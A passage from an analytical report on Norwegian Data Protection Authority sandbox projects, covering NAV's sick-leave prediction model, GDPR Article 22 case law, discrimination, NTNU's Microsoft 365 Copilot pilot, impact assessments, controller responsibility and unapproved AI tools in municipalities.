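NAV planned to give advisers a general description of the model, instructions for using it and an explanation of each prediction. An early design showed three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three to a shorter one. It also showed whether the employer and the person on sick leave thought a meeting was necessary. The model could have a hundred variables, too many for an adviser to go through in a busy day, so NAV would have to group them and select the most important. Datatilsynet recognised that this meant choosing between a more accurate explanation and one people can understand.

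Before making a prediction about people on sick leave, NAV would tell them that they could object to it making one. NAV also wanted to tell them how it had built the model and which variables it used, and was considering whether to show each person the main factors in their own prediction. Datatilsynet thought NAV might have to adapt the language and content for vulnerable people.

Advisers may rely on the model too much, a risk Datatilsynet called "snikautomatisering" (creeping automation). A new employee may find it particularly hard to disagree with a recommendation. Advisers may also rely on it too little by ignoring predictions that seem strange, and NAV would then have processed the data for no benefit. Datatilsynet recommended training, clear instructions and meaningful explanations of individual predictions. It also thought advisers should see how the model's results compare across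 relevant groups, which could help them notice discrimination.

These proposals are sensible, but the exit report includes no test of whether they work. An explanation can make advisers trust a wrong prediction as easily as a right one. Datatilsynet also warned that explanations may start to look standardised and become less useful over time.

### Automated decisions under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR bans fully automated decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which under the contract and consent exceptions include the right to have a human review the decision.

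Datatilsynet had little doubt that NAV's model was outside Article 22 as long as advisers really used it as decision support. It thought a significant effect could come from the decision about a meeting, but not from the prediction alone.

The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, almost two years after the NAV report. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

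Norwegian courts generally follow the EU Court's interpretation of rules that also apply in Norway, so Datatilsynet's separation of prediction and decision can no longer be relied on as a general rule. The NAV case differs from *SCHUFA* because NAV both runs the model and makes the decision, which makes the gap in protection smaller, and because a decision about a meeting is usually less serious than the refusal of a loan. But if advisers nearly always followed the prediction, it would be hard to argue that Article 22 did not apply just because an adviser made the final choice. That argument would be most doubtful when NAV calls someone to a meeting, because the person has a duty to attend.

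NAV would therefore need evidence of what advisers actually do. It could have some advisers record their own view before they see the prediction, then check how often they change their minds and whether they are right to do so. This would be more informative than the rate of agreement, which could be high even if advisers don't follow the model blindly, because good advisers and a good model should often agree. Datatilsynet recommended routines for discovering whether decisions had become fully automated, but did not specify a test.

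If the prediction does count as an automated decision, Article 22 allows it to use special categories of personal data only with explicit consent or on the ground of substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards. NAV relied instead on the ground for social security law to process its health data, so it would probably need new legislation to use the model as well as to train it.

The Court's February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) affects the explanation a person can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she had a right to know the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might, for example, explain how far different personal data would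 have changed the result. If it believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests.

The NAV report is out of date on the right to an explanation. Datatilsynet had noted that the text of the GDPR did not expressly give people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and that the recital mentioning one was not legally binding. The Court has now found such a right in Article 15, which concerns access to personal data, for decisions that fall under Article 22. NAV's idea of showing people the main factors would partly meet it, but a list of factors does not necessarily show what would have led to a different result.

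Datatilsynet thought that fairness and transparency might still call for an explanation of some predictions outside Article 22. It considered NAV's power over the people it serves a good reason to give one.

### The attention given to discrimination

Paul and Åm criticise the sandbox for paying more attention to individual privacy than to discrimination. They find that discrimination came up in the Ahus and NAV projects but was "much less prominent" than questions such as data minimisation, consent and unlawful monitoring. They attribute this to Datatilsynet's data protection mandate and add that the projects did not address structural discrimination.

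The criticism is fair for the sandbox as a whole, but less so for these two projects. Discrimination was the main subject at Ahus, and the NAV report has a substantial section on it. Datatilsynet also invited the Ombud into both projects because it recognised that many of the questions fell under equality law. However, NAV's report describes a method for comparing groups but gives no results, and Ranjbar and colleagues give none for the heart-failure model. The Norwegian cases are therefore more useful for planning a bias test than for judging whether a model has passed one.

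The Ombud has since taken on much of this work. *Innebygd diskrimineringsvern* (Aakenes Vik, 2023) is its guide to preventing discrimination in AI, with questions for five phases of development and use. Aakenes Vik also co-wrote the Ahus paper, and the hospital's AI policy uses the guide's title as the name of one of its requirements. The Ombud then commissioned *Algoritmer, kunstig intelligens og diskriminering* (Strand, 2024), a legal study of what the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act can and cannot do about algorithms.

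Paul and Åm expect the new sandboxes under the AI Act to look beyond privacy. The Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet) agreed in its consultation response, *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025), that Norway's AI law could make bias easier to prevent and discover. But it worried that the law relies heavily on companies regulating and certifying themselves, and that the arrangements for supervising them may be inadequate.

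## Responsibility and impact assessment: Copilot at a university and other bought-in tools

NAV and Ahus developed their own models, but many organisations buy AI, often as a new function in software they already have. Datatilsynet examined this in its 2024 project with NTNU, a university based in Trondheim with 9,000 employees and 43,000 students. NTNU wanted to know whether it was ready for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues, 2024), published in June, describes the university's experience. Datatilsynet's exit report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), published in November, covers the legal questions.

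### An assistant with the same access as its user

When a user types an instruction, Copilot searches the e-mails, documents, calendar entries and chats that the user can open. It sends the instruction and what it finds to a language model, then runs a second search before returning the answer. Skipenes and colleagues called Copilot a "clone" of its user because the two have the same access. Datatilsynet also used the word, but warned against thinking of Copilot as a person. Under the GDPR, it is only a means of processing data.

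NTNU repeatedly heard the argument that Copilot brings no new risk, since it uses only information that its user could already find. Skipenes and colleagues replied that speed makes a difference. An employee who wanted to know a colleague's mood could read all the colleague's messages, but this might take hours, whereas Copilot can answer in seconds. The answer may be made up, and it tends to confirm whatever the question assumed. The colleague cannot find out that anyone asked. Datatilsynet thought that using Copilot to assess a colleague's behaviour or performance was unlikely to have a valid legal basis.

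Copilot's speed also makes old mistakes in access control more serious. At the University of Oslo, job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments were open to all employees. The university argued that few people were likely to have seen them, because employees would have had to search for them or find them by chance. Datatilsynet accepted that this argument usually has some force, but thought it would be weaker where employees have Copilot, which easily retrieves documents they did not know they could open.

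### What NTNU tested

NTNU had a list of 376 administrative processes, from which the project picked 15 that involve open information. The project and Datatilsynet then chose three uses that are common in the public sector: gathering information and drafting a memo, summarising meetings, and handling cases by e-mail. Five IT administrators first looked for technical and security problems, particularly documents that too many people could open, and blocked Copilot from some areas. NTNU then expanded the test group to 10 people and later to 15.

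The university's data protection officer advised the first five testers to review their files beforehand and remove anything Copilot should not access. According to Skipenes and colleagues, the testers said they could not check all of their tens of thousands of e-mails and chats. The project leader accepted the risk, partly because none of the five handled personnel cases. Expecting 9,000 employees to do such a review seems unrealistic, since the five testers were IT specialists and could not do it even for a trial.

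Datatilsynet asked NTNU to do each task in three ways (with little more than Word, with Microsoft 365, and with Copilot) and to repeat the tests with different users. But Copilot had no Norwegian language pack until the practical tests were almost over, so NTNU had to change the plan. NTNU published no separate results because it expected them to go out of date quickly. The testers found Copilot could condense large files in minutes, a job that might take a person days. However, checking the answer sometimes took longer than doing the whole task by hand. Copilot worked best for people who already knew how to do the task.

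These impressions come from a small group and give other organisations little idea of how much time Copilot would save them. This also matters legally, because whether the processing is necessary depends partly on how much Copilot helps.

### Datatilsynet's advice and NTNU's decision

Datatilsynet recommended starting with the record of processing activities, a list controllers must keep of why they use personal data and whose data they use. For each task, the organisation should describe what would change with Copilot. The minutes of an internal meeting, for example, normally contain the participants' names and a summary of what they said. With Copilot, NTNU would also process a recording, a transcript, people's voices and whatever Copilot found in related documents. Drafting a memo may involve no personal data until Copilot searches the writer's mailbox.

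Before it switches Copilot on, the organisation should also limit each employee's access to what the job requires and label documents that contain sensitive personal data. It should then decide which tasks Copilot may be used for. Datatilsynet advised against using it, as a general rule, for tasks centred on people or their personal data, and wanted a very high threshold for using it where a public body exercises authority. A narrower tool, such as one that only transcribes recordings, may meet the need at less risk.

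Copilot's log also raised a problem under Norwegian employment rules. It records every instruction and answer, and some administrators can search it. Datatilsynet thought this probably fell under Norway's ban on monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment. The log would then be lawful only if its purpose was to administer the network or to uncover security breaches. Checking the quality of the service could count as administering the network.

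Datatilsynet concluded that Norwegian organisations can use Copilot, but "not for everyone and not for everything". NTNU decided not to introduce it across the university, partly because its own information was not in good enough order. It chose to start with selected roles and proceed in small steps.

Some of the advice was hard to follow with the product as it was in 2024. Mailboxes were among the hardest places to control, but Microsoft offered no setting to keep Copilot out of them. Datatilsynet suggested that users word their instructions to narrow the search, though it was unsure whether this would fully satisfy the requirement to use no more data than necessary. It also said it had no definite answer to how an organisation could ensure that Copilot reused data only for purposes compatible with the original one. NTNU, with more than 70,000 users, considered it "utopian" to depend on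 users behaving in a certain way. Its working assumption was that if something is possible, someone will do it, which is a good reason to rely more on restricted access than on guidelines.

### What a DPIA must contain

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. These include freedom of expression and protection against discrimination as well as privacy. Datatilsynet considers a DPIA necessary as a rule when generative AI processes personal data, because the technology is new and knowledge of its risks is still immature. The DPIA must contain at least:

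- a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures planned to deal with those risks and to show compliance with the GDPR.

According to Datatilsynet, NTNU's own DPIA did not meet these requirements. NTNU had assessed "M365 Copilot in the operational phase" as a whole and given legitimate interests as the legal basis. Datatilsynet objected that Copilot is a tool, not a purpose, and that nobody can judge whether data are necessary without knowing what they are for. NTNU had written that it could not feasibly justify all the data a user can access, but Datatilsynet thought this should be possible for a specific task.

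The workload is a clear concern for a university with 376 processes. Datatilsynet acknowledged this, but pointed out that one DPIA can cover similar processing with similar risks, and that work on one can be reused in the next. In written input to the Malthe-Sørenssen committee on AI in higher education, it also suggested that institutions coordinate their DPIAs of new digital tools. Published assessments such as *Vurdering av personvern i Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2025), from the county authority Vestland fylkeskommune, could save others some work, although each organisation must still assess its own data and tasks. NTNU's experience suggests that even a large organisation with close guidance can end up assessing the product instead of its specific use, which is what the law requires.

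If the DPIA shows that the risk would remain high despite the measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult Datatilsynet before starting. The controller must send the DPIA and explain the purposes, the safeguards and who is responsible for what. If Datatilsynet thinks the processing would break the GDPR, it must give written advice within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can prohibit the processing. The controller can avoid the consultation by dropping the plan, which is the option Datatilsynet mentioned first in the NTNU report.

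### A worked case: an e-mail about exam adjustments

Suppose a student e-mails NTNU to ask for extra time in an exam because of an illness, and attaches a doctor's letter. Datatilsynet mentioned a request for adjustments when discussing automated decisions. It thought the decision would significantly affect the applicant, so NTNU could not leave it to Copilot alone. The example of the student's e-mail does not come from NTNU's own DPIA. Datatilsynet's main e-mail example was an application for admission to a master's programme, and the project did not cover special categories of personal data such as health data.

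NTNU would need to define the purpose as a specific task, such as "checking whether a request for exam adjustments is complete and telling the student what is missing", because "answering e-mails more efficiently" would be too vague. It could probably rely on its public task as the legal basis, but it would also need supporting national law and an Article 9 ground for the health data.

It is doubtful that using Copilot here is necessary. Skipenes and colleagues noted that online forms help public bodies get all the information they need from the start. A form that required students to attach a doctor's letter would do most of the checking without Copilot or a search through other people's e-mails. NTNU would have to show that Copilot did the job considerably better than the form.

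The DPIA would then set out the main risks. The levels of remaining risk here are only examples.

| Risk | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The draft reply includes another student's health information | Move requests from the mailbox to a case system and restrict access | High while Copilot can search e-mails left in the mailbox |
| Copilot wrongly reports that the doctor's letter is missing | The caseworker reads the student's e-mail first | Low, but higher when staff are busy |
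| Information from the student's other cases affects the reply | Give the task to someone without access to those cases | Moderate |
| The log keeps a copy of the diagnosis | Shorten the storage period and restrict access to the log | Low |

The third risk matters particularly in public administration. Skipenes and colleagues gave the example of someone who applies for two jobs at NTNU. The university must treat the applications as two separate cases, even though the GDPR regards the applicant as one person.

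The first risk would probably be decisive, because NTNU would have to drop this use or consult Datatilsynet unless it could reduce the risk. Dropping the use seems better, since an online form is available. NTNU already has a similar rule for Copilot Chat, a separate assistant offered to all staff and students. The university's guidance page, *Copilot*, tells users not to process student cases with the assistant. An employee could still use Copilot Chat to improve the wording of a standard letter that contains no student's details.

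### Who is the controller when someone else built the tool

The controller is responsible for the DPIA, so an organisation that buys AI needs to know whether it is the controller. The controller is whoever actually decides why and how to process the data, even if a contract calls the seller a processor. The controller may be different for developing a tool and for using it.

A public body such as NVE, the energy directorate, would use Simplifai's e-mail archiving tool to meet its own duty to keep records, so it would be the controller when the tool is in use. Simplifai would normally be its processor, as long as it handled the e-mails only on that body's instructions. If Simplifai also trained its product on the e-mails to improve it for other customers, it would normally be a controller for that training, because the purpose would be its own.

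The same test can be applied to Ruter and Secure Practice. The answers below are inferences from the GDPR, and the two exit reports are the source to cite for Datatilsynet's own conclusions. If Ruter designs its app to analyse past searches and suggest journeys, it decides why and how a passenger's phone processes the data. Ruter would then probably be the controller in the use phase, even if the data never leave the phone and it has no access to them. The EU Court of Justice held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16) that a company with a Facebook page was jointly responsible with Facebook for processing visitors' data, although the company received only anonymous statistics. If the phones sent data back to improve the model, Ruter would also be the controller for that development.

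An employer that buys Secure Practice's service is a controller in the use phase, because it decides to have its staff profiled by cybersecurity risk. Secure Practice could be the employer's processor. But if Secure Practice helped decide the purpose of the profiles and which data went into them, the two could be joint controllers, and would have to agree on who informs the employees and answers their requests. Secure Practice would normally be the controller when it developed the product further for its own purposes. Keeping individual profiles from the employer would protect staff from having the profiles used in personnel decisions, but would not by itself end the employer's responsibility.

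### What a buyer can demand

The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their data processing, which it calls data protection by design. A company does not take on this duty merely by selling software, so a public body has to choose a suitable product and set conditions when it buys one. In the Simplifai project, Datatilsynet recommended that buyers gather information, consider whether machine learning suits the need, and make demands of the seller. It also found that public bodies needed much more guidance on doing this, including practical examples of requirements for tenders.

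In a later NTNU proposal, Skipenes and colleagues suggested two absolute requirements for buying AI tools: good documentation of the AI, including its purpose and data sources, and the ability to control or trace its results. Bidders would also describe how they had tested the AI, how users could switch it off, and how they handled its training data. A long list of absolute requirements could attract few bids or none, but with a short list the buyer could end up with a tool that breaks the buyer's own guidelines. NTNU also wanted buyers to budget for training and administration, and to plan how they would stop using the product.

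Such demands probably work better on a small supplier than on Microsoft. NTNU had to accept Microsoft's standard terms, and many new functions were on by default unless an administrator turned them off. The exit report did not assess how far Microsoft itself is a processor or a controller under the GDPR.

NTNU has had to keep reassessing even the simpler Copilot Chat. When Microsoft expanded the tool's functions for Outlook, NTNU limited employees to the Teams version from 19 March 2026 while it reassessed privacy and security. A DPIA done at purchase would not have covered the change.

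### Child welfare and unapproved AI tools

*Historisk KI-gjennomgang* (Blom, 2026) reported on 15 October 2026 that Datatilsynet had concluded that the municipalities of Kongsvinger, Stange and Ringsaker can use AI in child welfare. Erlend Methi, the authority's legal director, hoped the project report would help other municipalities considering AI.

The conclusion about child welfare need not conflict with the caution about Copilot, even though child welfare involves highly sensitive information and far-reaching public powers. A tool with a defined task and limited access to data poses different risks from an assistant that can search an employee's whole mailbox. The headline's "green light" should not be read as general approval. Before another municipality relies on the conclusion, it should check Datatilsynet's report to see which tool and tasks are covered, what conditions apply and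 whether the project was part of the sandbox.

Municipalities already had trouble keeping track of ordinary software. In spring 2024 Datatilsynet inspected 50 of them by letter, asking about digital learning tools in schools. Datatilsynet's *Funn fra tilsyn med personvernet i skolen* (2024) quotes the authority's director as saying that hundreds of tools were not assessed well enough.

AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, have added to the problem. *Advarer om ukontrollert KI-bruk i kommunene* (Rognsvåg, 2026) reported Datatilsynet's estimate that it had received 30 to 40 breach notices about their uncontrolled use between summer 2025 and summer 2026, a noticeable increase. Some notices concerned unauthorised tools that record and transcribe online meetings, while others concerned AI in web browsers that could read whatever an employee had on the screen. In one organisation,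 the Copilot built into the Edge browser could analyse and summarise documents in the case and archive system.

A breach at the University of Oslo began with 59 people using the meeting tool Read AI. The university then found that around 17,000 employees and students had been able to give unapproved suppliers access to data.

Eirik Gulbrandsen, a special adviser at Datatilsynet, told Rognsvåg the problem is that organisations do not know how they are using AI. This suggests that many have not mapped their use as the NTNU report recommends, but the notices do not measure how many, because organisations report only the breaches they discover. The increase in notices may partly reflect wider use of AI or better detection. Mapping approved tasks would also miss tools that employees install privately. Datatilsynet therefore advises organisations to stop employees from installing third-party apps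 without central approval, and to check for new functions in Microsoft's security updates.
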